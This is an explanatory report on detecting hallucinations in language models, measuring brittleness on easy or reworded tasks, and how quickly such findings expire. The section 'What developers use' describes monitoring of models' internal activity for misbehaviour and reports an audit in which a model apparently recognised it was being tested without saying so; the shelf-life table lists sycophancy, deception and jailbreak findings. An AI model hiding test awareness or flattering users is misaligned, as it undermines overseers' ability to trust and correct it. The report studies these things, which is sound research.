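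Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of question sets and models (Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters), compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping by meaning, and 0.687 for a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Farquhar and colleagues inferred that confabulations must be a major share of errors, because the classifier did worse even though it could in principle detect other kinds of error too. This inference is weaker now that better classifiers outperform semantic entropy.

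Sorting answers by meaning can also go wrong. When Llama 2 dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. The groups can also depend on the order of the answers, as Li and Du (2026) note in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. The judging model may match answer A with B, and B with C, but not A with C. If the software compares each new answer with the first member of each group, starting from A gives two groups, while starting from B gives one, with an entropy of 0. Li and Du instead let an answer belong partly to several groups, and report more stable results.

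Long answers need extra steps, because a model asked twice for a biography may write about the person's family the first time and their career the second. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The semantic entropy of these answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

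*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a shorter method. It sorts 25 responses to the same prompt by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither, then computes the entropy across those three groups. This method has a second weakness, since a claim that all 25 responses contradict would also score 0.

### Later tests on newer models

One broad comparison on newer models is by Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, who ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Their AUROC scores for question answering, averaged over up to eight datasets, include these:

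| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Probability of "False" | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction variant | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA, a probe | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

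Perplexity measures how improbable the model's own tokens were, on average, and needs only one answer. It did better on all four models than semantic entropy, which used five answers. Li and colleagues conclude that comparing samples generally works better than asking the model for its confidence, but on these questions stated confidence also did better than semantic entropy for three of the four models.

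In *BEACON* (2026), a detector that combined 31 measurements, including semantic entropy, scored 0.825 in its best run. Semantic entropy alone scored 0.595, and a version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.579.

Semantic entropy's scores depend at least as much on the test as on how new the model is, so a low score on a newer model doesn't by itself show that the method has stopped working. For Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues report an average of 0.63, while *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports 0.76, using ten answers per question and three datasets. On trivia questions alone it reports 0.83, and another study got 0.91.

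### Flagging invented names as the model writes

A probe requires less computation than repeated sampling because it uses activity the model has already computed. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still generating text.

One dataset of labelled answers started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for detailed factual answers, and added about ten times as many requests on further topics, including biographies, citations and court cases. Open models answered the requests. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates and other specifics in the answers, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported or not.

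The simplest probe takes a token's list of numbers from a layer near the end of the network, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability of error. A name or date gets the highest score among its tokens, because the error in "born in 2002" may be only in the last digits. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model, which can change what the model writes unless the training limits this.

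These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of errors caught when the threshold allows false alarms on 10% of correct items.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Stronger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
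| MATH (worked mathematics problems) | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

When most items are genuine, a false-alarm rate of 10% can make most of a probe's warnings wrong. If a model's answers contained 1,000 names and dates, 100 of them invented, the stronger probe would flag 72 of the invented ones and 90 of the genuine ones at the LongFact rates, so 90 of its 162 warnings would be wrong.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B in the middle of an answer and replace it with "I don't know". Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter threshold raised accuracy on the questions the model still attempted, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the probes are not reliable enough for production use.

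The probes target invented things, so they can miss a false connection between real ones, such as a claim that a real surgeon worked at a real hospital when she never did. But they seem to detect more than invented names, since they also found wrong answers to mathematics problems.

Probes trained on one model also worked on text that other models had written, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. In that setup, the probe uses the internal activity of a model processing the finished text, not that of the model that wrote it. This fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that a model's own activity is often no more useful for detecting its errors than another model's.

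### Checking claims against sources

Unlike these methods, source-checking systems such as FActScore and SAFE consult outside sources. They split an answer into claims, search for evidence on each one, and have a language model judge whether the evidence supports it. They can catch a falsehood that a model repeats every time it is asked, if the sources are right. They are also slow and expensive. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches.

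Source checking also makes errors. To test their labelling system, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 factual errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The system caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details they had left unchanged. On 50 real examples, a human checker agreed with the system 84% of the time. The researchers also used these labels to train and test the probes, so some of the probes' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels.

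When a search finds no evidence for a claim, whether the claim counts as a hallucination depends partly on the definition used. Obeso and colleagues counted claims with insufficient evidence as hallucinations, so an obscure fact that the model had learned correctly could be counted as invented. Sources can also be out of date, and a check against an outdated source could accept medical advice that has since been withdrawn.

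For a summary, the relevant source is the document being summarized. The general detectors do badly here, and in Li and colleagues' comparison none scored above 0.70 on news summaries for any of the four models. This may be because most of them measure the model's uncertainty, and a model can be quite certain of a detail that the document doesn't contain. A more direct test is to compare each claim in the summary with the document.

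Source checking is less useful for catching slips in reasoning. If a model subtracts two train times wrongly, a search can confirm both times, but the journey time may not appear anywhere, so redoing the calculation is a better test.

### Weak grading and unfamiliar topics

To score a detector, researchers first need to know which answers were wrong. Many have used a simple test based on ROUGE, originally a measure of summary quality, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. If the overlap is below a threshold, often 0.3, the answer counts as a hallucination.

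Grading answers by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, penalises correct answers for being long. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra". Only one of the nine words matches, so the answer gets a ROUGE score of 0.2 and counts as a hallucination, even though it is correct. A detector that only flagged long answers would therefore score well under this grading.

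*The Illusion of Progress* reports that when a language model graded the answers instead, the AUROC of perplexity for one Mistral model on questions people had typed into Google fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is not much better than guessing. (The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but that divides the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%.) Semantic entropy changed less, with its average AUROC going from 0.75 to 0.76 for Llama and from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral.

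Three people also graded 200 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, their consensus grades agreed with the language model's at 0.72 and with ROUGE's at 0.14. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE probably does better on ordinary answers.

The paper also reports that simple measures of answer length performed at least as well as semantic entropy. Length may sometimes be a real warning sign, if models write more when they lack a fact. But semantic entropy needs ten answers and a second model, so it should outperform a word count to justify the extra computation.

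Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a similar problem in the test sets. A simple comparison of texts, with no access to the model's internal activity, detected hallucinations almost perfectly on widely used sets, so the wording apparently revealed which answers were hallucinated. They then tested 22 detectors on 12 open models, controlling for such clues, and most did little better than guessing. Only two probes, SAPLMA and their own DRIFT, performed consistently well. The SAPLMA result is more persuasive because they didn't design that probe, and it also did well in Li and colleagues' comparison.

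Critics of probes object that a probe may learn the topics of its training questions instead of a general sign of error. Farquhar and colleagues found that their classifier performed worse when they trained it on one question set and tested it on another, and Orgad and colleagues found a similar drop across tasks that need different skills. Li and colleagues trained and tested their probes on different questions from the same datasets, which is an easier test than ordinary use.

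Obeso and colleagues found that their probes did about as well on medical questions held out from training as on LongFact. But probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short ones. A developer who wants to monitor long answers therefore needs labeled long answers, which are more expensive to produce.

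### When detection is impossible without labelled errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a more basic limit on detection. Their detector receives an endless list of true statements and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the right verdict about whether the model ever produces a false one. This is possible only when the detector could also work out the complete set of true statements from true examples alone, which earlier work in learning theory had shown is rarely possible.

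For example, suppose the statements are ticket numbers and the model produces every whole number. Either all of these numbers are valid, or only those up to some limit are. The detector receives valid tickets one at a time, with repeats.

If the detector is shown only tickets 1 to 5, repeatedly, it must eventually treat 5 as the limit and flag the model as hallucinating. Then ticket 6 appears. If nothing higher follows, the detector must eventually flag the model again, and at that point ticket 7 appears. If this goes on forever, every number turns out to be valid and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector has wrongly flagged it infinitely many times. No detector can avoid this by waiting longer, because the next ticket appears only after the detector has flagged the model.

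(Karbasi and colleagues' own example doesn't work. Their possible sets of truths are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and they conclude that detection is impossible. But a detector could assume that the smallest number it has seen generates the set, and it would eventually be right. The theorem doesn't depend on the example.)

The obstacle disappears if the list also includes false statements marked as false, because the detector can then check whether the model produces any of them. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method always works eventually, and argue that the result shows why human feedback matters so much in training.

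The positive result is weaker than it sounds, because it requires every possible statement to eventually appear on the list with the correct label, and the proof sets no limit on how long the detector may take. Real detectors must generalise from a few thousand labelled errors.

The negative result is also narrower than its title suggests, because it rules out a detector that eventually stops making mistakes in every possible case, but not one that is right 80% of the time. Semantic entropy uses no labelled errors and still does better than guessing on many tests. A system that looks up claims in reliable sources also has information that the detector in the theorem lacks.

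### What developers use

Developers monitor their models' internal activity, but the systems they describe are mainly for catching misbehavior. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of models in stages, starting with probes, followed by a model that reviews what the probes flag, then further automated investigation and finally people.

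Anthropic has developed tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. A description could still be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than accurate description.

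*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic considers it increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading only a model's text may catch fewer problems. But even a reliable description of what a model represents would not reveal that a myth it learned is false, because that requires checking the myth against evidence from outside the model.

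The table below compares the methods on four kinds of failure. Some verdicts are inferred from how a method works, because most large comparisons don't separate errors by cause.

| Method | Arbitrary invention | Consistent falsehood | Unsupported addition to a source | Reasoning slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for confidence | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Comparing repeated answers | Often, in short answers | No | Sometimes, if the addition varies | Often, if the slip varies |
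| Semantic entropy | Often, in short answers | No | Rarely | Mixed results |
| Probe | Often, with suitable training data | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often |
| Checking sources | Usually, if evidence is available | Usually, unless the source repeats the error | Usually, by comparison with that source | Rarely, without redoing the reasoning |

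## Brittleness: failures on small changes and easy questions

Asking a model the same question several times can expose an invented answer. It also shows how reliable the model is on questions it can answer. A model is brittle if it gets a task right but then fails when someone repeats the task or changes it in a way that should not matter. The best-known examples come from tasks that people find easy, and many of them no longer cause current models to fail.

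### What counts as brittle

Suppose a model correctly works out how long a train journey takes for a passenger named Anna, but gets the time wrong when a tester changes the name to Bilal. Two answers are too few to tell whether the name change caused the error. Ten attempts at each version would give better evidence.

| Right answers with "Anna" | Right answers with "Bilal" | Likely explanation |
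|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | The new name causes the failure |
| 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Random variation, with either name |
| 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Inability |

Random variation still counts as brittleness in the broad sense, because repeating a question shouldn't change the answer. But if a model is right more often than not, taking the most common of several answers will usually fix the problem. That remedy will almost always fail if the model gets the Bilal version wrong nine times in ten, because the most common answer will be wrong too.

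A question can also have more than one reasonable answer. If the timetable gives 9:15 and 10:05 without distinguishing morning from evening, a model that sometimes answers 50 minutes and sometimes 12 hours 50 minutes has not clearly failed. Testers can check for this by asking several people the question.

It can also be unclear whether a change should affect accuracy. A new name shouldn't, but new numbers can make a sum harder, and an extra sentence gives the model more to misread. If accuracy drops after either of the last two changes, the new task may just be harder.

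### Right once, or right every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 97% chance of success per attempt, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 99.9999%, but the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is only 88.5%, and for sixteen attempts (pass^16) it is 61%. Pass@k suits a mathematician who needs only one working proof and can have a computer check each attempt, while pass^k suits a company that uses a model to process the same kind of invoice every day.

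Pass@k can also make a model look more capable than it is. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a 94% chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts.

The formulas assume that every question is equally hard for the model, which is rarely true. Two models could both average 97% on a single attempt at 100 questions, one because it has a 3% chance of error on every question and the other because it always gets the same three wrong.

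| Model | Single attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors equally likely on every question | 97% | almost 100% | 88.5% | 61% |
| Errors always on the same three questions | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Retrying helps the model with scattered errors but not the one with fixed errors. However, a user can learn which three questions the model with fixed errors gets wrong and avoid them.

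At least one recent model is much more consistent in which questions it gets wrong. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (2026), the blogger NinjaHawk put 2,336 questions in science, mathematics and other subjects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, four times each. The model got about 93% right on the first attempt. If errors were equally likely on every question, it would have answered about 75% of the questions correctly all four times and almost none wrongly all four times, so about a quarter would have had mixed results. Only about 3% did, and the model got each of the other questions either right all four times or wrong all four times.

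NinjaHawk then asked the model the same 78 questions every day for a month, all of them questions with unstable answers. Accuracy stayed not much better than a coin toss, at 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten, with no statistically significant change. Some of the questions that the model always got "wrong" may have mistakes in the official answers. The project repeated questions word for word, so it does not show how rewording would affect accuracy.

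### School mathematics with new names and numbers

The classic test of rewording is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple. They started from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems that may have been in models' training data. They turned 100 of the problems into templates whose names and numbers could change while the solution steps stayed the same. The templates also limit which values can be used, according to *LPDS* (2026), a later study that reuses them. Mirzadeh and colleagues produced 50 versions of each problem, making 50 tests of 100 problems each.

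Most models did worse on the new versions. Google's Gemma 2 9B averaged 79%, compared with 87% on the 100 original problems. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, scored about 95% on both.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also highlighted how much each model's score varied among the 50 tests. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, but chance could easily explain that gap. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each problem, its scores on tests of 100 problems have a standard deviation of about four points, and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The eight-point drop from the original problems is better evidence of a real weakness. One plausible explanation is that the model had partly memorised the originals.

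Other versions changed the content of the problems. Adding one or two sentences that mattered to the solution lowered accuracy, unsurprisingly, because the problems then needed more steps. Adding a sentence that seemed relevant but wasn't lowered accuracy much more. (*LPDS* confuses these two changes and describes the one or two added sentences as irrelevant.) In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

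Such irrelevant remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65%. GPT-4o fell to about 63%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 17.5 percentage points. These drops are clearer evidence of brittleness than those from changed numbers, because the calculation stays the same. Yet the mistake is understandable, because nearly every number in a school problem is needed, and a model trained on many such problems may have learned to use them all.

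Newer models largely handle the simpler changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 original problems and varied their wording, format and surrounding text. Paraphrases and new formats had little effect on the stronger models. Irrelevant context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

The remaining mistakes on such problems may come more from misreading than from arithmetic. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a model that reasoned step by step in words did the arithmetic in GSM-Symbolic reliably. It was less robust to changed names and numbers when it instead wrote a program to calculate the answer, a method called PAL. If the model misreads the problem, running the program won't correct the mistake, but a model reasoning in words may still notice it and recover.

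Models still struggled with harder problems and stranger changes in early 2026. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, which the study calls a "striking anomaly". All the models handled changes of vocabulary relatively well. The open models did worst when the text was distorted or encoded visually, and some scored zero on such tasks.

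Some of these transformations change a problem much more than renaming a character does. People would probably also make more mistakes if they had to decode a scrambled problem before solving it, so part of the drop reflects the difficulty of decoding. But that difficulty can't explain why Claude did so much worse than GPT-5.4 on the same altered problems. Two models with similar reputations for mathematics can evidently differ greatly in how much they depend on clear presentation.

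### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that the researchers could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

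"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with versions of the same models that answered directly. The direct versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Shortly before that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Many readers took the paper as proof that the models were not really reasoning.

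Critics replied within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen objected that the models had to write out every move, and that the longest solutions exceeded their output limits. Some responses stopped early, with a note that the pattern continued and the rest was omitted to save space. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, models succeeded on a version with 15 disks. The original scoring could not distinguish a model that couldn't solve the puzzle from one that didn't write out the whole solution.

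The output limit explains only part of the collapse. At roughly ten tokens per move, a ten-disk solution needs about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000-token limit. The limit would rule out solutions for 13 or more disks, but models were already failing at about eight to ten.

Small errors that add up over a long solution better explain the failures on shorter puzzles. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, and one wrong move spoils the solution, it will solve eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks less than 2% of the time. Its accuracy per move is the same in all three cases, so a sudden collapse need not mark a new kind of failure. Real models may also become less accurate as the solution gets longer, which would make the fall steeper.

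Lawsen's other main objection is decisive for the puzzles it covers. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution, but the researchers still scored the models' answers as failures.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable river crossings, models could handle more than 100 pairs. But models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution in stages. So the criticism explains the river-crossing failure but only part of the Tower of Hanoi failure.

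Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system built from a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, could solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system prompted the model for one move at a time, supplied the strategy, and collected several answers for each move until one was far enough ahead in a vote. This works if a model's errors on single moves are rare and vary from one attempt to the next. The result suggests that the long puzzles were mainly a problem of reliability, though it doesn't show that a model could write the whole solution unaided.

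### Humanity's First Exam

The most detailed recent test of reliability on easy tasks is Humanity's First Exam, the source of the coffee-mug puzzle, which Google DeepMind published on November 24, 2026. Kelly and colleagues started with 500 trial prompts, drawn partly from failures that people had shared on social media, and used them to identify 23 skills, such as counting objects and following a formatting rule. They then wrote new prompts for each skill. The final exam covers 20 of the skills and has 136 families of four prompts, each with an original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Of the 544 prompts, 316 include a picture. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private to stop developers from training on the answers.

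An original prompt could enter the exam only if at least one of five models from early to mid-2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts. This biases the exam towards tasks that are hard for models, but less than it may seem, because one failure in 20 attempts was enough. A prompt that every model answered correctly 97% of the time would still have a 46% chance of qualifying. The rule may also affect the ranking. Two of the five models were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's, so the exam may contain more tasks that are hard for Gemini and Claude models than tasks that are hard for OpenAI's. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came first and second on single attempts.

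The prompts also had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a failure had to look absurd for such a capable model. Kelly and colleagues call this last requirement "shock value".

The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. On the stricter family score, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

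The family score requires all 16 answers to be right, but the researchers ran each prompt six times, not four, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, so they had to estimate the chance that four attempts would all succeed. The usual method takes every possible set of four from the six attempts and finds the fraction with no wrong answers. If one of the six is wrong, 5 of the 15 possible sets have no wrong answers, so the estimated chance is one third. If Kelly and colleagues used this method, one wrong answer in 24 would reduce a family's score by two thirds.

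#### Are the errors independent?

GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If every attempt at every prompt had the same independent 2.2% chance of error, the model would get all 16 answers right in only 70% of families. It actually did so in 92.4% of them, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. The table compares some ways the same number of errors could be spread.

| Pattern of errors | Families fully right |
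|---|---|
| Equally likely on every attempt | 70% |
| Twelve prompts always wrong, each in a different family | 91% |
| Three whole families always wrong | 98% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's actual score | 92.4% |

The actual result is close to what we would see if the model always got about a dozen prompts wrong. Other patterns are possible, such as the model getting each prompt in about ten families wrong roughly 30% of the time. Either way, the model has no trouble with most families.

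If errors were independent, the top five as a group would have family scores of about 52% to 72%, well below the actual 80.5% to 92.4%. Some drop is inevitable when a score requires 16 right answers instead of one, so the drop from 97% to 86% isn't necessarily a sign of hidden unreliability. It would have been much larger if the errors had been scattered.

Kelly and colleagues also report that the top five models scored 100% on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. On that description, a model could pass a family while always failing one of its four prompts, so the score does not show that the models have every ability the exam tests and merely use them inconsistently.

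Concentrated errors matter for agents, which must get many steps right in a row. Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks as its errors compound. At 97% per step, this happens in tasks of 23 steps or more. If the model always makes errors on the same steps, some of those tasks will fail every time and others never will. A company that runs the same task daily could learn whether its task is one that fails by testing it a few times, whereas scattered errors would keep appearing after the tests.

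#### Errors of sight, and the human comparison

About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for another 23%. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. A model that misreads the colors will answer incorrectly even if its reasoning is sound.

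The figures imply that wrong answers were at least about twice as common on prompts with pictures as on those with only text. The difference is therefore not just a result of the exam's makeup, although prompts with pictures are 58% of the exam and would account for most of the errors even if models were equally good at both kinds. This fits Gemini 4 Carbon's results, which depended much less on reasoning effort for visual tasks than for mathematics. The best models' remaining failures on easy questions therefore seem to have a good deal to do with how they take in images, and critics have reason to be cautious about treating them as failures of logic.

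People found the exam harder than its name suggests. Faisal reports that four people answered each original prompt, and the researchers kept only the prompts that at least three of them got right. He also reports that the four averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If this average covers the same answers used to select the prompts, all four people were right on about 63% of the prompts, and exactly one was wrong on each of the other 37%.

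The best models score 96% to 98% on single attempts, higher than the human average, even though the researchers chose prompts that are easy for people and hard for models. The comparison is rough because the human figure covers only the original prompts, while the model figures include the variations. The people also answered only once. Nobody knows how many would get all 16 answers in a family right, so the exam does not show that models are less reliable than people on these tasks. People presumably make different mistakes, such as overlooking a letter in a hurry, and would often correct them on a second look.

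### How long findings about brittleness last

Many claims about what models cannot do come from tests of models that few people still use. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to the results for each finding and compared the effect expected from that trend in September 2026 with the effect in the original paper.

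If a fifth or less of the original effect remained, they classified the finding as expired. For example, a finding would have expired if a change of wording originally lowered accuracy by 30 points and now lowered it by five, a sixth of the original effect. Findings with more of their effect left were classified as weakened, persisting or strengthened. Because the classification depends on the overall trend, a finding can expire even though the effect remains strong in some models.

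| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing references, overlooking facts in the middle of long texts, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Failing questions that require two linked facts, inventing software packages, hallucinating in niche subjects, falling for jailbreaks |
| Persisting | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
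| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favoring their own writing as judges, praising what the user likes, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

The weakened group also includes the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction cannot state it in the other. For instance, it may name a celebrity's mother but fail to name that woman's child. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired, as had six of the eleven about deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

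The findings dated from late 2022 to late 2025, according to Губайловский's Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Effects that disappeared took about 16 months on average to do so. The quickest to disappear, a tendency to reason at length about simple sums, was gone in about six weeks.

Newer models fabricate far fewer references, for example. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a reference. Turner (2026), in a blog post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, puts the leading models' rate at or near zero.

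A finding can count as "expired" even if some of the effect remains. If the effect is simply the share of fake citations, the threshold is a fifth of 55%, or 11%, so a group of models that invented one reference in ten would still meet it. That rate would be far too high for a lawyer. A real reference may also fail to support the claim attached to it, which remained common in the HalluHard tests even with web search. The shelf-life study classes hallucination in niche subjects as weakened, not expired.

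Another drawback of repeating the original prompts is that developers know about famous failures and can train models to avoid them. A model that now counts the letters in "strawberry" correctly may have become better at counting, or may have seen that question many times. Humanity's First Exam, which used newly written prompts, still found plenty of errors in counting objects in pictures. This is a different task from counting letters, so the result doesn't contradict Queen and Zou, but it shows why passing one test is only weak evidence that a model will pass related ones. New versions of the old questions, like those in GSM-Symbolic, would better test whether the underlying weakness has gone.

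#### Old models in new papers

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, measured how far published research lags behind model releases. The study covers 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that compared language models with each other, with people or with some other standard. For each publication, Gabashvili checked whether the developer of the newest model tested had already released a successor. Among the 2026 publications whose model had a known successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release.

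This figure leaves out models with no known successor, which would include the newest ones, so it somewhat overstates the share of all research that is out of date. A successor's release also doesn't make earlier findings false. Slow peer review is not the main cause of the lag, because 80.6% of the journal articles that appeared after a successor's release were submitted after it too. Preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, tested models that were on average 109 days newer than those in articles newly submitted to journals, after adjustment for the year and the source of the records.

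Turner gives an example from the journal *PLOS One*. An article from April 2026 reported that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on some kinds of exam question, but all the AI's answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The comparison may be sound for GPT-4o, but a reader in 2026 would naturally apply a general claim about AI to much newer systems.

#### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

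The fastest recent improvement was on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, a result ARC Prize verified (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

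That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%. Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the same setup, so the perfect score doesn't show that Astra is the better model at these tasks. Even the lower figures are far above those from March. But the 30-point difference between Astra's two scores also means that a failure on such a test may come from the software around a model as well as the model itself.

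## Whether failures show that understanding is shallow

Critics have concluded from many failures on easy tasks that language models don't understand what they are doing. For example, if a model that can do research mathematics miscounts the mugs in a picture, a critic might say that it never understood counting. Two of the best-known arguments against machine understanding, however, don't depend on mistakes and start from the fact that language models learn from text.

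### The octopus test

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

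The octopus manages small talk, because its replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help, because that would require connecting the words to real things.

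The argument rests on three premises:

- Meaning is a relation between an expression and something outside language, namely what the speaker intends to communicate.
- Text contains only the expressions.
- A system can't learn a relation if it sees only one side of it.

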